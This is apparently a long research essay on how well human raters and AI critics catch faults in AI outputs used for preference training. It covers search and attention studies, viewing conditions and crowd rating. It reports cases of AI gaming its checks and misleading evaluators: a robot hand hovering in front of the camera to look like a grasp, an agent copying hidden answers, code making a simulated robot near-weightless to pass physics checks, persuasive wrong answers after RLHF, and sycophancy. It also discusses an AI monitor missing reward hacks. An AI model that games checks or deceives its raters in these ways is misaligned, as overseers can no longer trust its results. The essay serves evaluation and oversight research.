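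*The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used a scan with a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across instead of a gorilla, which radiologists could reasonably say is not their job to spot. Of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules, 66% missed the mass. When another 30 searched for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it.

That second result suggests that describing the search broadly would reduce the problem. "Check anything that could be false or misleading" covers more unexpected faults than "check the citations", though it gives less help to someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent citations. A developer could also split the raters into three groups, with one looking for known exploits, one looking for anything wrong, and one voting without any warning. If the first group finds invented citations in 5% of answers and the third still prefers those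 answers, the developer learns that the exploit exists and that it fools unwarned raters.

### Does accuracy fall with repetition?

Even well-trained raters may stop applying their training. The television standard limits sessions to half an hour on the assumption that tired people judge badly, but studies of repetitive labelling have produced conflicting results on how soon judgment gets worse, or whether it does at all.

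Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012), in *Social Turing Tests*, asked people to tell fake social-media profiles from real ones, and crowd workers made more mistakes as they went along. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found that crowd workers' accuracy stayed steady over weeks and months of describing photographs, writing questions about them and checking other people's answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and agreed with one another less and less.

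| | Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues | Hata and colleagues | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,059 crowd workers | 815 crowd workers who did at least 100 tasks | 3 students |
| Work per person | 10 or 12 profiles | At least 5 hours, often far more | About 3,500 tweets over ten weeks |
| Standard of comparison | Profiles known to be real or fake | Other workers' majority votes | The other two students |
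| Change | Accuracy fell | Average accuracy moved by 1.3 points or less | Agreement between pairs fell from about 94% to 68% |

Differences between the tasks explain some of this. Checking whether a photograph shows a zebra with stripes is easy even for a tired person. Spotting a fake profile takes more attention. Some of the most accurate judges read messages on the profile such as "do I know you?", which someone in a hurry would skip. Spotting a subtle exploit is more like spotting a fake profile, so the stable results for photographs are only mildly reassuring.

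Pay may matter as well. The workers judging profiles earned about a cent for each one, so they could earn more by rushing, while the photograph tasks paid about $6 an hour. Judging twelve profiles takes only a few minutes, so the falling accuracy looks more like hurry or boredom than exhaustion, and a half-hour limit would not prevent it. The 84 computer scientists and students whom the researchers called experts also sped up, but they stayed accurate over 50 to 100 profiles. By majority vote, communications undergraduates working for course credit missed 6% of fake profiles on the American version of Facebook, compared with 9% for the experts and 19% for the crowd workers. None of these groups had special training in spotting fakes, so motivation may explain part of what looks like expertise in this study.

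Workers' freedom to stop probably explains much of the stability in the photograph study. Hata and colleagues tested whether workers adjust their effort to the standard required for payment. They told some workers that they needed 96% on recent attention checks, told others 70%, and didn't tell the rest the standard. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group. But 200 of the 267 workers told the standard was 96% quit after falling below it. Struggling workers left instead of improving, and tired workers could presumably do the same, so the long-term averages cover only those who stayed.

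The Setswana project needed all three students to label every tweet, but they could put the work off. In the last batch, the first and last labels for a tweet were more than 20 days apart on average. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the later batches coincided with tests, assignment deadlines and end-of-semester preparation. Agreement was nearly perfect for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and much lower when the labels were more than a day apart. The early batches had both shorter delays and fresher annotators, so this doesn't show that delay caused the disagreement.

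Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that runs of identical labels grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. They read this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. There is another possible explanation. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run length is about

1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

With the final mix of labels, mostly negative and neutral, this gives an average run length of 1.6. A student who labelled 60% of tweets neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive would average 1.8 even if they considered every tweet carefully. The longer runs could therefore come from a change in the tweets or in how a student understood "neutral". Speed is no better as a warning sign, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high.

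No study here varied the task, pay and freedom to stop separately, so I can't rule any of them out. Piece rates can plausibly explain the quick decline among crowd workers, and freedom to stop can explain why the long-term workers seemed tireless. A developer can check for fatigue directly by planting known faults of equal difficulty early and late in each session.

Developers can also choose raters who are good at the task. In Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues' simulations, extra votes from the whole crowd did not reduce misses, and slightly increased them in two of three countries. Keeping only workers with at least 70% accuracy cut the miss rate to 10% or less. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the workers and measure their performance. In a cleaner test, Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy on their first five tasks predicted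 their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 points on average.

### Misses rise when faults are rare

About half the profiles in the 2012 study were fake. In a rater's work, exploits may appear in only one in 20 outputs, or one in 1,000, and there is good evidence that people miss a larger share of them when they are rarer.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one display in ten did, they missed 16%, and when one in 100 did, they missed 30%. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. People also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

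Some of these misses may have been accidental key presses by people used to answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same option with X-ray images of luggage, in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, many misses remained, since the option doesn't help people who never saw the target.

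The effect also appears among professionals doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening programme over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

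Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that rarity mainly raises people's criterion for reporting a target and leaves their sensitivity about the same. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy when abnormalities ranged from 2% to 28% of cases, possibly because their measure of accuracy is designed not to depend on the criterion.

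A changed criterion can badly mislead a developer who tests raters on a batch where half the answers contain planted faults. Suppose the raters catch 40% of invented citations in that batch and wrongly flag 5% of clean answers. In the real data, only 5% of answers have an invented citation, and the raters' criterion rises by 0.5. They now catch 23% and wrongly flag 1.6%, so they flag about 2.7% of all answers. If the developer estimates prevalence with the correction described earlier, using the rates from the test batch, the result is

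(0.027 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = −0.07

A negative share is impossible, and the developer would probably conclude that there were no invented citations. Measuring both rates at a realistic prevalence avoids this mistake, but it takes many more judgments.

Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to adopt a better criterion, and most failed. They succeeded by interrupting the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. People then kept the better criterion for a while when targets were rare and feedback stopped. A developer could give raters similar practice with planted exploits. This would probably also increase false alarms, which may be acceptable if an expert checks every flag. It works only for exploits the developer knows how to plant, and practising on them could narrow the raters' attention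 the way looking for nodules did.

### From visual search to AI outputs

Looking for a duplicated limb in a crowded picture is visual search, so the results above probably apply fairly directly. Checking text is different, because an invented citation is in plain view and the rater has to decide whether to look it up. Rarity could still matter, since someone who has looked up 50 real citations may not bother with the next. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar effect in *Hacking the Human*, where participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common.

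Rarity can also make people more willing to report a target. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purplish ones blue. People also became more likely to call faces threatening when threatening faces were rare, and research proposals unethical when unethical ones were rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, attributed the difference in direction largely to feedback. People became more reluctant to report rare targets if they learned after each answer whether they were right, and more willing if they didn't.

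People who rate AI outputs seldom learn whether they were right, so they might become stricter about borderline faults, such as a slightly exaggerated claim, as exploits become rare. Being stricter wouldn't help them catch a fault they never notice, and it could add false alarms.

The biggest difference between all these search experiments and an ordinary preference vote is that people in the experiments knew what they were looking for and had to say whether it was there. Raters in a preference vote don't have to search for a fault. They can choose the more attractive picture after two seconds, and the vote doesn't show how long they looked or what they checked.

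## Experiments on viewing conditions and access to evidence

Even a careful rater will miss a fault that appears too small or too dim to see. In *Streaming across viewing conditions*, Hammou, Krasula and colleagues (2026) measured how much distance and brightness matter when people judge streamed video. They compressed 16 clips at three strengths, and also made versions by lowering the resolution and then enlarging the picture again. Thirty people compared versions of the same clip on two 55-inch televisions, each 1.1 or 2.2 metres away. The picture averaged 51 candelas per square metre at normal brightness and 5.6 when dimmed. Viewers could watch for as long as they liked, but had to look at the original at least once before choosing the version closer to it.

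Across 25,762 choices, faults were harder to see from further away and on a dimmer screen. For heavily compressed, low-resolution clips, the best and worst conditions for spotting damage differed by about two just objectionable differences, equivalent to winning about 91% of votes. Medium compression of a full-resolution clip became invisible on a dim screen seen from 2.2 metres. Distance had a larger effect than brightness, which mattered most in dark scenes. For one clip, a viewer far from a dim screen would need only an eighth of the data for the same apparent quality as a viewer close to a bright one.

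A pilot experiment also showed that viewers favoured the brighter of two screens, even though the question was about closeness to the original, not attractiveness. Hammou and colleagues therefore never asked viewers to compare a bright screen with a dim one. The reward model HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright lighting. If people also lean towards brightness when asked about something else, a generator could win votes by brightening its pictures, though the pilot varied the screens, not the pictures.

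Mohammadi and Ascenso (2024), in *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment*, say that changes in viewing conditions affect pairwise tests less than ratings. They don't test this claim, but it is plausible because a dim screen usually dims both pictures in a pair. Comparing pairs doesn't help if the dim screen hides a fault altogether. Suppose a fault makes a picture one unit worse at close range but only 0.2 units worse from across the room. From across the room, the clean version gets 55% of votes instead of 75%, and the number of votes needed to show that it is better rises from about 30 to about 680. Conditions can also affect which version people prefer. Hammou and colleagues describe an earlier study with three televisions, in which viewers' preference between high-dynamic-range and ordinary video depended strongly on the television.

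How much this matters for AI pictures depends on the size of the fault. Suppose a picture 1,024 pixels wide is shown 6 cm across on a phone held 30 cm from the eye. A finger 20 pixels wide covers about 13 minutes of arc, far more than the one minute that normal eyesight can resolve. The strokes of small lettering, two pixels wide, cover only 1.3 minutes. On a monitor 60 cm away that shows the picture 30 cm across, the strokes cover 3.4 minutes. Someone using a phone could therefore miss garbled lettering on a napkin, but a sixth finger would be large enough to see. Zooming in, as Men and colleagues did to reveal faint damage, would fix this for the lettering.

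### Time to look

People can miss a sixth finger in an AI-generated picture if they don't look at the hand. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports an experiment on a public website where people judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. The main phase collected about 540,000 responses to 599 pictures. After a person's first five pictures, the website randomly set the display time for each new one to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit.

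People correctly identified 72% of the AI pictures after looking for one second, 77% after five seconds, 80% after ten and 82% after 20. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, then levelled off. People had therefore become better at telling the two apart in those first five seconds, because simply answering "fake" more often would have lowered their accuracy on photographs. The effect was much larger for some pictures, including one that went from 27% correct at one second to 70% at 20.

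The researchers also labelled the faults in 218 of the harder AI pictures. Functional faults are objects that couldn't work or details that make no sense, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, or unreadable text. Accuracy on pictures with these faults improved by 18% when viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, compared with 11% for anatomical faults and for stylistic ones such as waxy skin. Viewers identified a picture of three students with malformed fingers as AI-generated in 84% of responses, but did so in only 54% for a tennis player whose racket was lopsided and loosely strung. Reward hacking can also produce functional faults, such as the distorted rackets that Hong and colleagues found.

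Fake pictures may be hard to spot partly because of where people look. When participants explained why a picture seemed fake, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional faults. In the pictures the researchers labelled, functional faults were slightly more common than anatomical ones, at 59% and 51%. The comparison is rough because the comments also covered easier pictures, but it suggests that people check hands and faces before objects.

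These participants knew that many of the pictures were fake, so raters who haven't been warned may do worse with the same viewing time. But the researchers had picked the most realistic of more than 3,000 generated pictures, so faults in typical AI pictures should be easier to spot.

### Crowds and laboratories

Crowd workers on assorted laptops mostly agree with laboratory viewers, even though screens and viewing distances affect judgments. When Naderi and Cutler had crowd workers rate clips that laboratory viewers had already rated, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.95. In *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (2015), crowd scores for still pictures correlated at 0.985 with those from a separate study.

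Viewing conditions affected how closely ratings matched laboratory scores. In one of Naderi and Cutler's experiments, ratings from people who passed the viewing-distance check correlated at 0.93 with the laboratory scores, compared with 0.83 for those who failed. In another, leaving out the screen calibration lowered the correlation from 0.95 to 0.91.

*Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024) found weaker agreement, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores from a pilot study and a crowdsourced one across 320 videos. Pilot participants gave bad videos lower scores and good videos higher scores than the crowd did. The crowd workers who rated translations for Freitag and colleagues also bunched their scores together.

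All these correlations cover a wide range of quality, so they are a poor guide to how well a crowd detects faint damage. A crowd can get a very high correlation by separating terrible clips from excellent ones, even if it can't rank the excellent ones. After Naderi and Cutler adjusted for general differences in how the two groups used the five-point scale, the crowd's averages still typically differed from the laboratory's by about a third of a point. Across all the clips, whose laboratory scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, the correlation is 0.95. If the mismatch is the same size at every level of quality, the correlation would be about 0.64 among a group of nearly perfect clips with a standard deviation of 0.3.

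Crowd and laboratory raters also disagreed about some obvious damage. Their scores differed significantly for 16% of clips, and half of those clips came from the two lowest data rates. Naderi and Cutler suspect that screen size explains this, since the laboratory used a 40-inch screen and crowd workers typically had screens of 11 to 24 inches. Disagreements about faint damage may be underrepresented in the 16%, because a significance test with about 20 ratings per clip detects large gaps more easily than small ones.

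In *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) ran the same comparison task in a dark laboratory room and on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw three distorted versions of a landscape photograph and said which of two was more similar to the third. The researchers then used some of the answers to predict the rest, and predictions from the crowd's answers were only slightly less accurate than those from the laboratory's. They chose this task partly because it should depend less on the exact display. They wrote that they would not be surprised if methods for measuring just noticeable differences failed with crowds, because those methods rely on trained observers and tight control of what they see.

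Men and colleagues, and then Testolina and colleagues, later measured faint damage with crowd workers by using software to exaggerate it first. Mohammadi and colleagues describe another method, which shows each comparison to a randomly chosen person and treats the whole crowd as one observer. It estimates how much compression it takes for people in general to notice, but not whether a particular rater with a particular phone would notice. So crowds can measure faint damage with suitable tools, but the high correlations between their results and laboratory results are not evidence that they see it in an ordinary vote.

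### A robot hand in front of the camera

A larger screen and more time don't help if the camera angle hides the fault. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, an early form of RLHF. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to answer. They were told to judge only what happened in the clip, and they could answer "can't tell".

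The standard reward for these robot tasks included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. People can't see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. Removing it made the comparison between human feedback and the standard reward fairer, but the experiment therefore couldn't show whether human feedback would have produced robots that strained their joints.

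Longer clips were more useful per comparison than shorter ones, and in the games they were often easier to judge because they gave more context. An agent trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it, which gave them context that the clips lacked.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the research, describes a failure that is not in the paper. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. OpenAI says the lines addressed "this particular problem", but the post does not report how often people were fooled before or after the change.

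A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand between the camera and an object can look almost the same as a hand grasping it. Hovering in the right place is probably also easier to learn than grasping, and training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp. DeepMind (2020) later used the case as an example of inaccurate human feedback. The votes were wrong, but the raters may have judged sensibly from the picture they had. In Lang and colleagues' terms, two different events produced nearly the same observation.

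The white lines fixed a problem the researchers had already found by making the two positions of the hand look different. A second camera to one side would have done the same, and might also have exposed tricks they hadn't noticed.

### Source documents, tests and logs

Raters can check a written answer against the source document or a search engine, much as they would use a second camera. For a program, they can check the source code, the tests and the log of what the agent did. A rater with only a minute can't use much of this material, and Wen and colleagues' raters worked under time limits. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggested that giving raters search engines and AI assistants can improve their judgments.

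*BenchShield*, a system for detecting cheating in tests of AI agents, includes examples showing that the evidence needed varies from case to case. In one task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. In one run, the agent did this from the records. In another, it downloaded the hidden answers from a public website, converted them into the required format and submitted them. Both runs got full marks. Someone comparing the two submitted files couldn't tell which agent had cheated, because a list of customers doesn't show how it was made, but the agent's log shows the download.

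In another task, the agent had to write a program that would make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The program it submitted first edited the design file to make the robot's parts almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass the physics checks. A rater who ran the program and looked at the test results could easily conclude that it worked. Reading the code would have been more useful, since a comment in it describes the altered robot as "checker-friendly" and "near-massless". Letting raters run a program is therefore not always enough, because an exploit that defeats the tests can also mislead a rater who relies on them.

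The human annotators who labelled the *BenchShield* runs had far more evidence than a typical rater. Three people independently reviewed each of 456 runs, using the task files, the agent's actions, the result and the checker's own records. In roughly a fifth of the exploits, the agent had tried to take advantage of something the checker never relied on. The annotators could settle these cases only because they still had the reward records and the checker's output.

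*BenchShield* also includes an experiment in which the judge had less evidence, but the judge was an AI model, Claude Opus 5, rather than a person. The model received the task, a transcript of the agent's actions and the final result, but not the records kept by the surrounding system. It judged whether each of 40 runs contained reward hacking, and repeated this three times. Its average accuracy per trial was 36.4%. Taking the majority answer from the three trials, the researchers found that the model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

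*BenchShield* concludes that a transcript alone doesn't carry enough information for reliable detection. But missing information can't fully explain this result, because a judge guessing at random would flag honest and dishonest runs equally often. This model flagged honest runs more often, which gives it a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.7. Something in the transcripts must have misled it, or it applied a different definition of reward hacking than the annotators did. For example, it may have flagged agents that considered an exploit and abandoned it, and passed those whose cheating looked like routine work.

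With records from the surrounding system, *BenchShield* was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict. It gave no verdict in 18 of 144 runs, and counting those as errors would lower the figure to 84%. That is still much higher than 36.4%, but the two tests used different runs, and the full system also had automatic checks and a team of specialized AI auditors. The comparison supports the view that a transcript can leave out facts that matter, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the missing records or how well people would do with the same transcripts.

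### What it would take to expose each exploit

The table shows what a rater would need to catch each of these exploits.

| Exploit | What a rater would need |
|---|---|
| Garbled lettering on a napkin | A larger picture |
| A badly strung tennis racket | More time, and a reason to look at the racket |
| A robot hand in front of an object | Depth cues or a second camera |
| A program that makes a robot weightless | The code, and the skill to read it |
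| An invented citation | A library or search engine |
| Answers copied from a hidden file | The log of the run |
| An attempt to cheat that may have had no effect | The checker's records |

Better screens, shorter distances and longer viewing times should help judges spot the problems with the lettering and the racket, but would not help them detect the copied answers or the invented citation.

Checking answers against outside evidence takes time, but a developer may not need to check many. Detecting the invented citations in 5% of the earlier writing assistant's answers took about 26,000 votes per group, or over 430 hours at a minute per vote. Someone with a search engine could instead check 60 randomly chosen answers in ten hours, assuming five citations per answer and two minutes per citation. That sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one answer with an invented citation,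 and the checker would know which citation it was.

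## Experiments testing whether people catch known faults in AI outputs

Checking 60 answers can show that a model invents citations, but not how many of the fake citations raters would have accepted. To measure that, researchers need outputs already marked as right or wrong, and raters who judge them without seeing the marks.

### Accepting wrong answers after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested people on a language model's outputs from before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and produced an argument for it. A reader with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and a student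 had ten minutes to run it, write tests for it and decide whether it worked. Wen and colleagues determined whether the program was correct with a much fuller set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

These judges were probably better than typical online voters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a trial that removed people who were very inaccurate or agreed with whatever the model wrote. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Each task had 250 questions. No one judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after training.

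In one of the two reading runs, the reward model had learned from earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and in the other it had learned from Arena votes. In the programming run, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because students in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple. The students' verdicts correlated with the rule's at 0.59, almost as strongly as with one another's (0.63), but with the programs' true correctness at only 0.49.

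| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose in every run, although the outputs were correct only slightly more often than before. In the first reading run, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

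Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the rise in error rates. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. One student wrote four tests, saw a program pass them all and declared complete confidence in it, though it passed only 27% of the official tests. A few gullible people don't explain the rise either, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of readers in the two reading runs and for nine of the ten students. With so few students, the increase in their error rate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

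Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward, then tested people on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than in the ordinary runs. So whether further training makes a model's mistakes more convincing depends partly on the choice of reward.

All these people judged one output at a time, which makes the experiment indirect evidence about pairwise votes. It is possible to estimate what would happen with pairs. Suppose a voter compares two wrong outputs, one from before training and one from after. The voter picks whichever they would have accepted on its own, and chooses at random if they would have accepted both or neither. In the first reading run, the later model's win rate is then

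0.5 + (0.651 − 0.410) / 2 = 0.62

The same calculation gives 62% for the other reading run and 59% for programming. A developer would see a clear improvement from one set of outputs to the other, even though every output in both sets is wrong.

The reading task offers only two answers, so two wrong outputs must defend the same one, and a vote between them can reward only the better argument. If only one output is wrong, the arguments contradict each other, which at least gives the voter a reason to look at the passage. Wen and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether seeing opposing arguments helps people with questions like these.

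### A dispute about the training

After publication, other researchers found that, during training, the code for the reading task kept only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 89% of the training passages and 86% of the validation passages as insufficient. The reward model was given none of the passage. In nearly nine cases out of ten, then, the language model had no way to work out the right answer and the reward model had no way to favour it, so training could improve little besides how persuasive the argument sounded.

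The critics repeated the run that used Arena votes, this time giving both models the full passages. These were too long for Llama 2, so they replaced it with a newer language model, Llama 3.1. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original run.

The critics then shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text explains much of the original model's failure to improve. In their reproduction of the original run, accuracy had fallen as the reward climbed. This time it didn't fall, so the newer model or the new instructions must matter too. The critics had a tight computing budget and didn't test those two changes separately.

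They also didn't repeat the human study or test the other reading run. In the programming task they found milder problems, such as a length limit that cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

The original researchers replied that they had meant to study flawed supervision. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that a reward model that never sees the passage is a realistic stand-in for people who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

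This reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the language model. Judges often lack the source, but a developer who wants correct answers about a passage would normally let the language model read it. The reading runs are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. The programming run is better evidence, though it comes from ten students and a reward the researchers designed to imitate them.

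The findings about people are more reliable. The readers had the whole passage, and the answer key doesn't depend on the model's training, yet people still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. The exact rates may not apply to other models, because a model that hasn't read the passage has to invent much of its argument.

Nobody has measured how convincing the repaired model's remaining mistakes are. If people accepted 70.2% of them, the rate in the original run, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would still fall, from 24% before training (51% wrong × 46.7% accepted) to 20% after (28% wrong × 70.2% accepted). Users would then be better off with the trained model, even though raters would miss a larger share of its mistakes.

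### Planted flaws and AI critics

An AI critic might help people catch more faults by pointing out possible ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries that answered a question about one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. For each question, one person wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then listed every criticism of a summary they could think of, with no time limit. In half the cases, they also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

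People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. That is a substantial gain, but even with help they missed the flaw more than half the time, although they knew they were looking for faults. One reason may be that the instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted similar shares of the criticisms from unaided raters (73%) and raters aided by the critic (71%), but aided raters made more criticisms. Aided raters averaged 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62 for unaided raters, which implies about 0.39 invalid ones compared with 0.23. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate in the sense used earlier, because every misleading summary contained a flaw.

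Help also lowered people's ratings. When rating model-written summaries, unaided raters criticized 54% and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while aided raters criticized 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, but the unaided raters' higher score still partly reflected faults they had missed.

Two years later, OpenAI tried the same approach on computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and record them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes on each review, much longer than a typical vote takes. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code, caught substantially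 more of the bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviews being too short, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked without it, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an imaginary bug. A critic can therefore help people miss fewer bugs but lead them to report some that don't exist.

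McAleese and colleagues also looked for naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's training data by running CriticGPT on answers that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

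The two percentages have different bases, so they don't establish a fourfold gain in detection. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, so its advantage depends on how often it objected. If it had objected to a quarter of all the answers, the problems it exposed would amount to 6% of the total, the same as the second rater found without help.

OpenAI reports that people who review code with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time. This figure needs to be read with care because it comes from preference votes, in which another contractor compared an aided review with an unaided one, and contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better overall. They agreed much more when they had a description of the planted bug, because they could then check whether each review mentioned it.

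OpenAI has since built a reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The new reviewer can examine a whole code repository and run programs. OpenAI says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment. Developers can tell the new reviewer to report only problems that are critical and certain, or to report as many as possible. The first setting misses more real bugs and the second raises more false alarms, because changing the setting changes the reviewer's criterion for reporting a problem. Newer models can reduce both kinds of error at once.

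### Picking the working program from a pair

McAleese and colleagues tested whether people could pick the working program from a pair, which is a different task from finding bugs in one program. Each pair contained two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run the code. They chose correctly less often on harder problems. Criticisms from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy.

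The researchers suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic. ChatGPT solved them so rarely that the researchers had to generate many attempts to find one that worked, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failed solutions. A stronger critic might do better, and so might contractors who could run the programs. Still, this is one of the most relevant experiments for pairwise judgment, because every pair had a known right choice. It shows that people can struggle to choose correctly even when they know that only correctness matters.

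Saunders and colleagues also began with comparisons before switching to lists of criticisms. They found that criticisms written by people significantly improved raters' accuracy. Those written by a model produced only small gains that could have been due to chance, though raters did compare summaries faster.

Saunders and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined judgments of five unaided people. If a criticism helped a rater notice a fault that most of those five had missed, the rater's better choice would count as a mistake. Comparing summaries with planted flaws would have avoided this problem, but they abandoned that approach because it took too much labelling to detect an effect.

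### Votes for agreement

People can also reward a fault because they like it. One such fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 partly because of sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the origins of sycophancy using 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowd workers' choices from these features. The model was right 71% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

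Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that an answer would win, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A preference this small is easy to overlook in any one vote, but a model trained on thousands of votes can still learn it.

This analysis can't prove that agreement caused the votes, since answers that agree with the user may differ in other ways too. Sharma and colleagues therefore also showed people convincing answers that confirmed a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the truthful answers, but not reliably. Wen and colleagues point out that the model in this study had explicit instructions to deceive, so the result shows that skilful flattery can win votes but not how often a model would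 flatter without being asked.

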